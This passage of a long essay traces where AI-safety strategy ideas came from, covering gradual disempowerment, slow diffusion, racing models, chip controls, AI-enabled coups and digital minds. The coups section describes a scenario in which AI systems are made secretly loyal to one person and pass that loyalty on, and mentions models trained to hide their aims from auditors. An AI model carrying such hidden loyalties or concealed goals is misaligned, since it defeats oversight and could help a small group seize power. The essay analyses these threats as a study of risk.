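States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that this dependence pushed rulers to share power and provide services. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse orders to fire on a crowd. A state that taxes AI companies and has automated its police and army would need far less from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can ignore the public.

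Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would correct one another. If the state taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, for example, they argue that people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The researchers suggest tracking AI's share of national income, taxing AI revenues and requiring human oversight of important decisions. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would profit from evading them. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

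Hardly any of these ideas came from the AI safety community. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that AI might replace people in nearly all cognitive work, price them out of basic goods and leave them too weak to defend their property. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book on rentier states in 1987. Kulveit and colleagues also drew on work from within the community, including Christiano's essays on gradual loss of control and a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies trade mainly with each other and stop needing human customers.

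The six people who put this together worked in or near the community:

| Author | Affiliation | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | ACS research group, Charles University | AI alignment; trained in physics |
| Raymond Douglas | Telic Research | AI risk |
| Nora Ammann | Advanced Research + Invention Agency; ACS | AI safety |
| Deger Turan | AI Objectives Institute; Metaculus | AI and forecasting |
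| David Krueger | Mila, University of Montreal | Machine learning |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto | Machine learning |

Kulveit and colleagues listed no affiliations with departments of economics, politics or sociology. They recommended that people from those disciplines work on the problem, but sent the short version of their own paper to a computer science venue, the International Conference on Machine Learning, which published it in July 2025.

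The argument about the state also appeared separately that year. Drago compared AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*, and he and Rudolf Laine developed the comparison in a series of essays. According to Krugman, Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993 for the claim that countries rich in minerals tend to do worse in the long run. Drago argues that this happens because a government with oil money gets little back from educating its people, and that whoever owns labour-replacing AI will have the same incentive on a larger scale. The series outline recommends making institutions more democratic as AI grows more powerful.

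The strength of this analogy depends on whether oil damages democracy, which political scientists dispute. Most published studies find that it does, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This weakens the prediction but supports the remedy, since it suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. Oil is also a poor match for AI in one respect, because its owner can leave it in the ground, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals.

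One reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that job losses hardly matter, because AI that can run the entire economy must already be dangerous enough to get rid of people. This objection assumes that very capable AI will turn against people. Someone who thinks that alignment will probably succeed has more reason to worry about the intelligence curse, because obedient AI would still leave most people without bargaining power.

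Many economists would object instead that the owners of capital will stay in control. Companies answer to shareholders, who are people and who do extremely well in Hanson's model. In a reply that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Beren Millidge pointed to the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners keep their influence only if their wealth grows as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 45 per cent a year and a family's wealth by 40 per cent, the family's share halves in about twenty years, even though its fortune grows more than 800-fold.

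Millidge's example supports only the milder outcome, since the aristocrats lost influence but seldom starved. The argument also doesn't depend on his reply, because most people own little capital and would lose their influence even if every present owner kept control.

More recently, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. This assumption is questionable because building AI takes power stations, chip factories and enforceable contracts. If the economy or the state decayed badly enough, progress might stall before people lost control for good.

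People outside the AI safety community supplied a model for each of the three institutions, and Korinek and Stiglitz came close to making the full argument about the economy. None of them explained why the three failures would reinforce each other or what someone worried about AI should do. "Gradual Disempowerment" added both, seven years after Korinek and Stiglitz and thirty-five after Tilly.

### Slow diffusion

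How urgent all this is depends on how quickly AI can take over people's work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it will take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. They used the phrase to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to advise on how to treat the technology.

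They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Then people have to start using the products, and organisations have to change how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products. A model that passes every bar exam, for example, does not change a law firm until the firm redesigns its work, trains its staff and satisfies its insurers.

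The historical evidence comes from economists. When factories first bought electric motors, many used them to drive the same shafts and belts that steam engines had driven, and gained little. Large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam also did little for British productivity until after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson and two other economists applied this reasoning to AI in 2017 to explain why impressive systems had not yet raised productivity.

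Narayanan and Kapoor based a strategy on this history. They argue that if change is slow, governments have time to respond through ordinary legislation, and drastic measures to stop the technology from spreading do more harm than good. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they explain that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because a criminal who wants to use AI for a cyberattack does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. For misuse, they argue separately that society can strengthen its defences and that this will work better than trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands.

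They wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. Thompson noted that economic growth was still average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and jobs and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. These figures fit slow diffusion, but they would also fit the early years of Hanson's model, in which machines raise wages as long as they do only some of the jobs.

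The community replied quickly. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, accepted that the effects may be gradual at first but denied that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It suggested that some of the policy advice might still be right, but for the opposite reason, that AI is not normal and so a country must not let its defences fall behind. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, asked whether the label was misleading, since Narayanan seemed to expect something like AGI within a few decades. If he does, he and many members of the community disagree mainly about when it will arrive.

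The most important objection is that AI might speed up its own adoption. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor believe that each advance must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. But an AI that became superhuman at programming might learn general skills that let it advance in other areas with little feedback from the real world. A capable AI might also redesign a law firm that adopted it, which electric motors could not do for factories.

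Economists have not settled this either. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. A light bulb raises productivity until everyone has one, a dynamo leads to many further inventions, and a microscope makes research more productive. The microscope is closest to the loop that Cunningham and colleagues study. Under their narrow acceleration, both sides could be right for a while, with very fast progress inside AI companies and slow change everywhere else.

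Here too, people outside the AI safety community supplied the whole argument, including the history and the advice. The community has debated it widely, but there is little sign that any of its main funders has reorganised its plans to prepare for decades of slow change.

### Coding the four ideas

The dates for growth and lost influence are the most open to challenge. Gubrud's paper was already available when Hanson announced his, so Gubrud may deserve the credit for growth. This would not change the coding, since he was also outside. A reader who thinks the argument about lost influence must cover the state as well as the economy would date its first statement to 2025 and code it as inside by network.

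| Entry | Explosive growth | Copied minds | Lost influence | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Machines that replace labour could make the economy grow about ten times faster | Cheap copies of a worker would drive wages down to the cost of running a copy | People lose influence over institutions that no longer need their labour | AI will take decades to change the economy, so ordinary policy can keep up |
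| First statement | Hanson, 1998 | Hanson, 1994 | Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018 | Brynjolfsson and co-authors, 2017 |
| First full strategic argument | Davidson, 2021 | Hanson, 1994 | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 |
| Adoption | By 2021 | By 2008 | By 2025 | Debated, not adopted |
| First author by discipline | Outside (economics) | Outside (economics) | Outside (economics) | Outside (economics) |
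| First author by network | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| What outsiders supplied | The model | The model and the strategy | The models | The model and the strategy |

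## Where the ideas about racing, chips and seizures of power came from

If AI can make an economy double every year or two, whoever gets it first could soon dominate everyone else, so governments and companies have a reason to hurry. People outside the AI safety community supplied many of the ideas about how people will compete for AI and use it against each other. Political scientists have studied arms races and coups for decades, and trade officials have long decided which computers other countries may buy. But the argument that a race makes AI more dangerous came from people at MIRI and FHI.

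### Competition makes developers take more risk

A company that spends three months testing a new system gives its rivals three months to catch up. The company keeps most of the gains if the system works, while everyone suffers if it causes a catastrophe. Each developer may therefore take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. A planner who accepts this argument will care how many projects there are and how much their developers fear each other, because a safety method doesn't help if developers feel too rushed to use it.

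The core community's first texts on the subject compared AI with nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed how controlling intelligent software would differ from controlling nuclear technology. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. They argued that after an intelligence explosion, a lead of even a few months could amount to many generations of technology, which might be enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

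They also noticed where the nuclear comparison fails. Manhattan Project scientists checked whether a test could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that this was extremely improbable. Leaders in 1945 therefore never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk to everyone alive in order to get a decisive weapon, and the nuclear record doesn't show what they would have done. Shulman and Armstrong expected the states that were most optimistic or careless about the danger to take the lead.

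In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this into a mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

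Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

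s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
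| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

As one would expect, more teams and more enmity make this race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up the difference, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay in front. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that developers could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging their projects, but acknowledged that secrecy would make trust harder to build.

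Armstrong and colleagues' model draws less on the study of international relations than its subject suggests. Its seven references are all to works on AI or dangerous information, and none is about arms races. The comparison with nuclear rivalry came through Shulman's earlier papers, and the method came from game theory, which economists and scholars of arms control both use. The closest older work is a set of models of patent races that economists published from 1979 onwards, in which firms compete to make a discovery first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work. The patent-race models already included competition for a prize, and Armstrong and colleagues added the risk of disaster.

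Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote a paper on patent races in 1983, turned to AI in 2026, when he and Andrew Koh modelled two AI firms that decide how fast to advance when both face the same risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that, in their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict the main result of *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so no team can respond to its rivals. When firms choose repeatedly, each can slow down on condition that the other does, but only if it can see what the other is doing. A planner who relied on the 2013 model alone might favour secrecy when the better advice is to let rivals inspect each other.

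*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the link between weakness and risk. Volunteers played a game in which the unsafe option was faster, and those who were behind chose it more often. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Volunteers in a game have much less to lose than a company or a state, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

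The main dispute now is whether racing is rational. Its defenders often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its supporters overestimate what the winner would gain. Any risk estimate from the model also depends heavily on who counts as a competitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If all 72 were serious contenders with e at 1 and μ at 1.5, the first formula would put the risk at 98 per cent, but few of them could have won.

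Shulman worked at MIRI when he wrote about racing, and MIRI announced the 2013 report as partly his work there. By 2020 the idea was standard. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda from within the community, lists unsafe development races among the social conditions that make catastrophe more likely. Racing therefore counts as an idea that came from inside the community and was adopted with almost no delay, although most of the tools for studying it had existed in economics for thirty years.

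### Structural risk

In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

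In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used this case to argue that people had been sorting the risks badly. Most analysts divided them into misuse, in which somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories draw attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed also taking a structural perspective, by examining how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how existing incentives affect the way people build it. They compared a disaster to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

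On this view, AI can do great harm even when it works perfectly and its users mean well. A nuclear power deters attack because it could still strike back after being hit. If AI helped a rival find its hidden submarines and missiles, the nuclear power might fear losing them and fire first in a crisis. This could happen even if no AI system took part in the war. Better safety engineering and stricter rules against misuse would not remove this danger, so a planner who takes it seriously has to fund work on treaties, shared norms and ways to verify compliance.

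Nearly all of this argument comes from the study of international security. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is a well-known theory about the First World War. European armies depended on interlocking railway timetables, so a government that wanted to mobilise had to do so quickly and completely, and a defensive step could look like the start of an attack. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked whether AI would make defensive actions harder to tell from offensive ones. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis had made that distinction central to the study of the "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Other scholars had already applied the idea to computer networks, where a state may break into a rival's systems to defend its own.

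Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale and an affiliate of Dafoe's centre at FHI. Dafoe, who belongs to both the AI safety community and political science, had earlier studied reputation and honour as motives for war. The two complained that social scientists, apart from some economists, had been slow to study AI. In this case, the knowledge reached the AI safety community because FHI had hired someone who already had it.

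*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article with introducing the idea of structural risk. The general point wasn't completely new to the community, since the racing model also describes harm that no single team intends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say that analysts of nuclear strategy had already warned that AI might make deterrence less stable. Their article added a category that covers both cases and a reason to look for more of them.

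The AI safety community has only partly adopted the idea of structural risk. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, put the article on its reading list. But *What we're missing*, a later forum post, argues that structural risks still get too little attention compared with misalignment and misuse. One reason may be that funders can more easily pay for testing a model than for changing how states treat each other.

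### Computing chips as a point of control

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Bombs require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI research needed "only skilled researchers and computing hardware". They wrote that inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every member country to verify a treaty.

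Many people who work on AI policy now believe almost the reverse. The largest AI systems need many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design those chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them. A government with influence over those companies can limit who trains a leading model. Few AI researchers in 2011 used computing power on anything like today's scale, so people now disagree with Shulman and Armstrong more because the facts changed than because the reasoning improved.

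Trade officials were already familiar with restricting a rival's access to computing hardware. During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted the sale of computers to the Soviet bloc. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors to Chinese supercomputing centres because it believed the centres did work connected with nuclear weapons. Neither policy was about AI, but an official who had worked on them would hardly have needed an AI researcher to explain why a country might withhold chips from a rival.

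Several people connected chips with AI policy before the rule of October 2022, in different ways:

- Tim Hwang, a technology-policy researcher, complained in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that most writers on AI and society ignored hardware. He examined how chip designs and supply chains might affect the technology's future.
- Carrick Flynn, who had worked at FHI, advised the US government in 2020 against export controls on general AI software and in favour of controls on chipmaking equipment. He wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.
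- The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, recommended in 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of its rivals in advanced chips and coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment with its allies.
- Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain basic technologies, including advanced chips.

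Sullivan and the commission wanted an advantage over China, while safety researchers wanted to use control of chips to regulate AI. Girish Sastry and his co-authors explained this purpose most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that regulators can detect large stocks of chips, count them and deny them to people who break the rules, and that having so few suppliers makes this easier. The paper appeared sixteen months after the export controls, so it cannot have inspired them.

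It is harder to say who persuaded the officials, since they made their decision in private. But the practitioners did have ties to the community. Open Philanthropy had provided most of CSET's initial money. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had worked at FHI and had published a paper on human extinction that Shulman and Armstrong cited. He moved to the White House in 2021, as did Tarun Chhabra, a national-security specialist who had been a fellow at CSET. People with ties to the community could therefore have influenced the rule, but it might have been the same without them, since officials who feared China's military had sufficient reasons of their own.

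The controls have changed several times since then. The United States tightened them a year later, partly to stop companies such as Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is advanced but not its best, to approved Chinese buyers. Reuters reports that his administration then approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies by May 2026.

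Chinese companies had also found that they could rent chips abroad instead of buying them. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule to prevent this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and formally cancels the worldwide requirement of 2025.

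Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that China has its own restrictions on importing the H200, meant to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s or related chips to China.

Chip smuggling remains a problem. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, including servers full of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but the company opposes a bill that would require such checks. Inspectors could use similar software for some of the monitoring that Shulman and Armstrong considered so intrusive.

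The racing model gives reasons to think chip controls could make AI safer and reasons to think they could make it less safe. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.5 ahead with e at 0.5 is completely safe. If the measures that protect its lead also raise e to 1, its safety falls to 0.5, and it would need to double its lead to be completely safe again. The officials who wrote the controls were mainly trying to increase the lead. Much of the disagreement about the controls among people who worry about catastrophe is about how much the controls also increase enmity.

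### A small group using AI to seize power

Kulveit and colleagues worried that states would slowly stop needing soldiers and officials. A faster danger is that one person gains command of the AI that replaces them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators now need other people's cooperation, and that advanced AI could remove that need. If so, whether perfectly obedient AI is safe depends partly on whom it obeys.

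The simplest way to seize power with AI is to do it openly. In a crisis, a head of state might insist that military robots follow presidential orders, and hurried officials might not settle what the robots should do if those orders are illegal. The chief executive of an AI company could instead work in secret, replacing the research staff with obedient AI systems and telling them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until the army bought one. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to hack the state's weapons, design new ones or plan a political campaign.

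Davidson and his co-authors took much of their account of how coups work from political scientists. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable so that nobody thinks resistance is worthwhile. An AI adviser that most officers rely on could tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, also begins with how to stage a coup without AI.

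The influence is also visible in the remedies. The report recommends that no one person should command enough military AI to take over a country, and that armies should buy systems from several independent developers. Rulers have long divided their human forces so that one can resist another, a practice called counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who commented on the report, found in her book on the practice that it makes coups less likely to succeed but more likely to turn into civil wars. The same might be true when an army buys its AI from several developers.

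Outsiders had warned about the central danger long before 2025. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic argued that troops may turn against a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with fully autonomous weapons would not have to fear this. A second report in 2014 considered police use of such weapons. Political scientists such as Michael Horowitz have since argued that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may find autonomous weapons especially attractive. The economist Bryan Caplan had written about the danger of permanent totalitarianism in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Shulman and Armstrong cited Caplan when they discussed what a state might do with a monopoly on advanced AI.

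Insiders added most to the hidden route. It depends on technical questions, such as whether an auditor can detect a goal that developers have trained a model to conceal. A specialist in coups would have had little reason to ask such questions in 2012. Safety researchers had already trained models that hide their aims, although such deception is still basic and easy to discover. The report also came from well inside the community. Davidson had worked at Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute, and he and Finnveden did most of their research for the report while working at Open Philanthropy.

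The community took up the report quickly. Davidson discussed it on podcasts from 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser within effective altruism, and from the Future of Life Institute. But this was about thirteen years after Human Rights Watch's 2012 report. Davidson and his co-authors cite neither that report nor Caplan's chapter, so they may have reached the central idea independently. Even if they did, missing the earlier report is evidence of narrow attention, because Human Rights Watch published its warning during a prominent campaign against autonomous weapons.

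The coup argument also changes what a planner should think about racing. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a single merged project would make a coup easier, because no outside group would have AI good enough to check the project's systems for secret loyalties. They accept that one project might race less and guard its secrets better, and say the balance is complex. Someone who had spent the twelve years between the two papers working towards a merger would have good reason to reconsider, so the coup argument is a strong candidate for a crucial consideration.

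### Coding the four ideas

The chips column is the hardest to defend because the credit depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim did not have to mention AI, the first statement would come from Cold War trade officials, and the lag would be decades long. Researchers close to the community would probably get the credit if the claim had to include a safety purpose. Hwang's paper is a provisional compromise between these two versions. The coups column also depends on wording, since Human Rights Watch wrote mainly about leaders keeping power rather than plotters taking it.

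| Entry | Racing | Structural risk | Chips | AI-enabled coups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Competing developers cut safety to finish first | AI can cause disaster by changing incentives, without accident or misuse | Control over chips gives governments influence over who builds advanced AI | Machines that never refuse orders could let a small group take or keep power |
| First statement | Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Hwang, 2018 | Human Rights Watch, 2012 |
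| First full strategic argument | Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | National Security Commission on AI, 2021, for national advantage; Sastry and co-authors, 2024, for safety | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025 |
| Adoption | By 2013 | Partial | By 2020, through CSET | By 2025 |
| Approximate lag | None, since insiders wrote it | Short, where adopted | Two years | Thirteen years |
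| First author by discipline | Inside (safety institute) | Outside (political science) | Outside (technology policy) | Outside (human rights law) |
| First author by network | Inside | Mixed | Outside | Outside |

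## Where the ideas about digital minds, social harm and unforeseeable effects came from

Hanson's uploaded lawyer keeps copying herself until her wage barely makes life worth living. Someone planning for such an economy could worry about the human lawyers she displaces or about the uploaded lawyer herself. Philosophers have asked what people would owe to artificial minds since the 1960s, decades before the core safety community existed. Other outsiders supplied arguments about the harm AI already does and about how little anyone can know of an action's long-run effects.

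### The moral status of digital minds

A moral patient is a being that matters for its own sake. If some AI systems are moral patients, a plan that protects every human could still go badly wrong, because companies might mistreat millions of systems. Safety researchers would also need to reconsider their methods, since they deceive models in tests, rewrite their goals and switch them off, which would be hard to defend if the models mattered as people do.

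In 1964 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a paper on whether robots could be conscious. He argued that facts about a robot's construction could not settle the question, so people would have to decide it. He favoured counting robots as conscious because he thought discriminating by the hardness of a body was as silly as discriminating by skin colour. He also thought robots' civil rights might one day become a practical problem.

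Insiders came to the subject by considering what a future superintelligence might do inside its own calculations. In 2008 Yudkowsky worried that a powerful AI might predict people's behaviour by simulating them in such detail that the simulations were themselves people, and then delete them. Bostrom called this "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*. Concern about a future superintelligence gave companies little reason to ask how they should treat their own products.

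In 2015, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain it. They argued that some possible AI systems would not differ from people in any relevant way, and so would deserve as much consideration. They denied that a system would matter less because people had made it, and thought its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger, as parents owe more to their children. They also said designers should make systems that provoke emotional reactions suited to the systems' real moral status, and should avoid making systems whose status is unclear.

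The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already drawn a harsher conclusion in 2003, when he called for a ban on attempts to create artificial conscious selves. He argued that the early ones would probably be defective and might suffer. In 2021 he proposed a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

That same year, Shulman and Bostrom, then both at FHI, published a chapter on a problem that would arise even if digital minds were happy. Such minds might run faster than people, cost less to support and feel more pleasure. A planner who wanted only to maximise total welfare would then give them everything and leave people with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom looked for arrangements in which both people and digital minds could do well, and thought this was possible if the economy grew large enough.

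None of these arguments shows that any actual system is a moral patient. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argued that one might be by about 2035, and described two routes. On the consciousness route, being conscious is enough to make something a moral patient, certain kinds of computation are enough for consciousness, and some AI system will soon perform them. One candidate for such computation is a "global workspace", which lets the separate parts of a mind share information. The agency route makes the same argument with planning and reasoning in place of consciousness.

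They claimed only that each route is a realistic possibility. If someone gives the three steps of the consciousness route probabilities of 90, 30 and 40 per cent (invented figures), the whole route has a probability of about 11 per cent, which is too high to ignore. The middle step is the most disputed, since anyone who thinks that only living bodies can be conscious will put its probability close to zero.

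Long and colleagues saw serious risks in both directions, so they did not recommend simply giving AI systems the benefit of the doubt. Treating a moral patient as an object could repeat what happened with farm animals, whose suffering people were slow to recognise once whole industries depended on it. The number of AI systems affected could grow even faster than the number of farm animals did, because training a model takes an enormous amount of computing power but running each copy takes much less. Treating an object as a moral patient could seriously harm people and animals if their interests were sacrificed for a machine that has none. The researchers asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating those systems properly.

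The report had ten authors, including the philosophers David Chalmers and Jonathan Birch. Three had worked on it at Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies AI welfare, and one of them, Kyle Fish, had joined Anthropic before it was published. Long and colleagues wrote that for most of the previous decade AI companies had treated the subject as imaginary or very distant. They saw signs of change at Google, which was advertising for a researcher on machine consciousness, and at Anthropic, where the safety researcher Sam Bowman had argued in a personal capacity for preparing commitments on AI welfare.

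Anthropic has since done the most in public. It announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and in August it let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. These steps cost little, and none would slow down a product. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious. His advice is close to Schwitzgebel and Garza's first rule if, as he assumes, the systems are not conscious.

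The AI safety community had noticed the problem of digital minds by 2008 and was paying people to work on it by 2021. But academic philosophers did much of the work that companies later acted on, and they brought it to the companies directly.

### Whose values AI systems carry

Companies train large language models on text from the internet, and some groups of people write much more of it than others. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors examined this imbalance in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. OpenAI had collected the training text for GPT-2, an early model, from pages linked on Reddit. In surveys, about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men, and a similar share were under thirty. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. A common method deleted any page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, including pages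 where gay and transgender people used some of those words about themselves.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also warned of "value-lock". Social movements change how people talk, but a model trained on old text keeps reproducing the old way of talking, and retraining it is expensive. Effective altruists worried about the same mechanism on a larger scale. They use the term "value lock-in" for the danger that advanced AI could fix one set of values in place for thousands of years or more.

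Gebru worked at Google when she wrote the paper, and Google objected to its publication. She left in December 2020, and she and Google disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Critics took the episode as evidence that the companies that build AI also have power over the people who study its harms.

According to *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the field of science and technology studies has recognised for more than forty years that every technological system is political. On this view, citizens have to take part in deciding what "safe" means, because people who disagree about values will also disagree about which harms to prevent.

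Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, turned this into a criticism of AI safety itself. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a sociologist who had been acting director of the White House science office. They wrote in *Science* when Britain was putting £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models and companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the usual technical agenda could not answer the most important questions. An engineer who makes a model do exactly what its developer wants has solved the alignment problem as many people define it, but has also made the developer more powerful.

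Long before this, the community had asked whose values AI should have. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, partly because he thought programmers had no right to decide everyone else's fate. But he treated the question as part of designing a single future machine. Bender and Gebru asked it about products that companies were already selling, and people could follow their recommendations, such as choosing and documenting training text more carefully, without agreeing about superintelligence.

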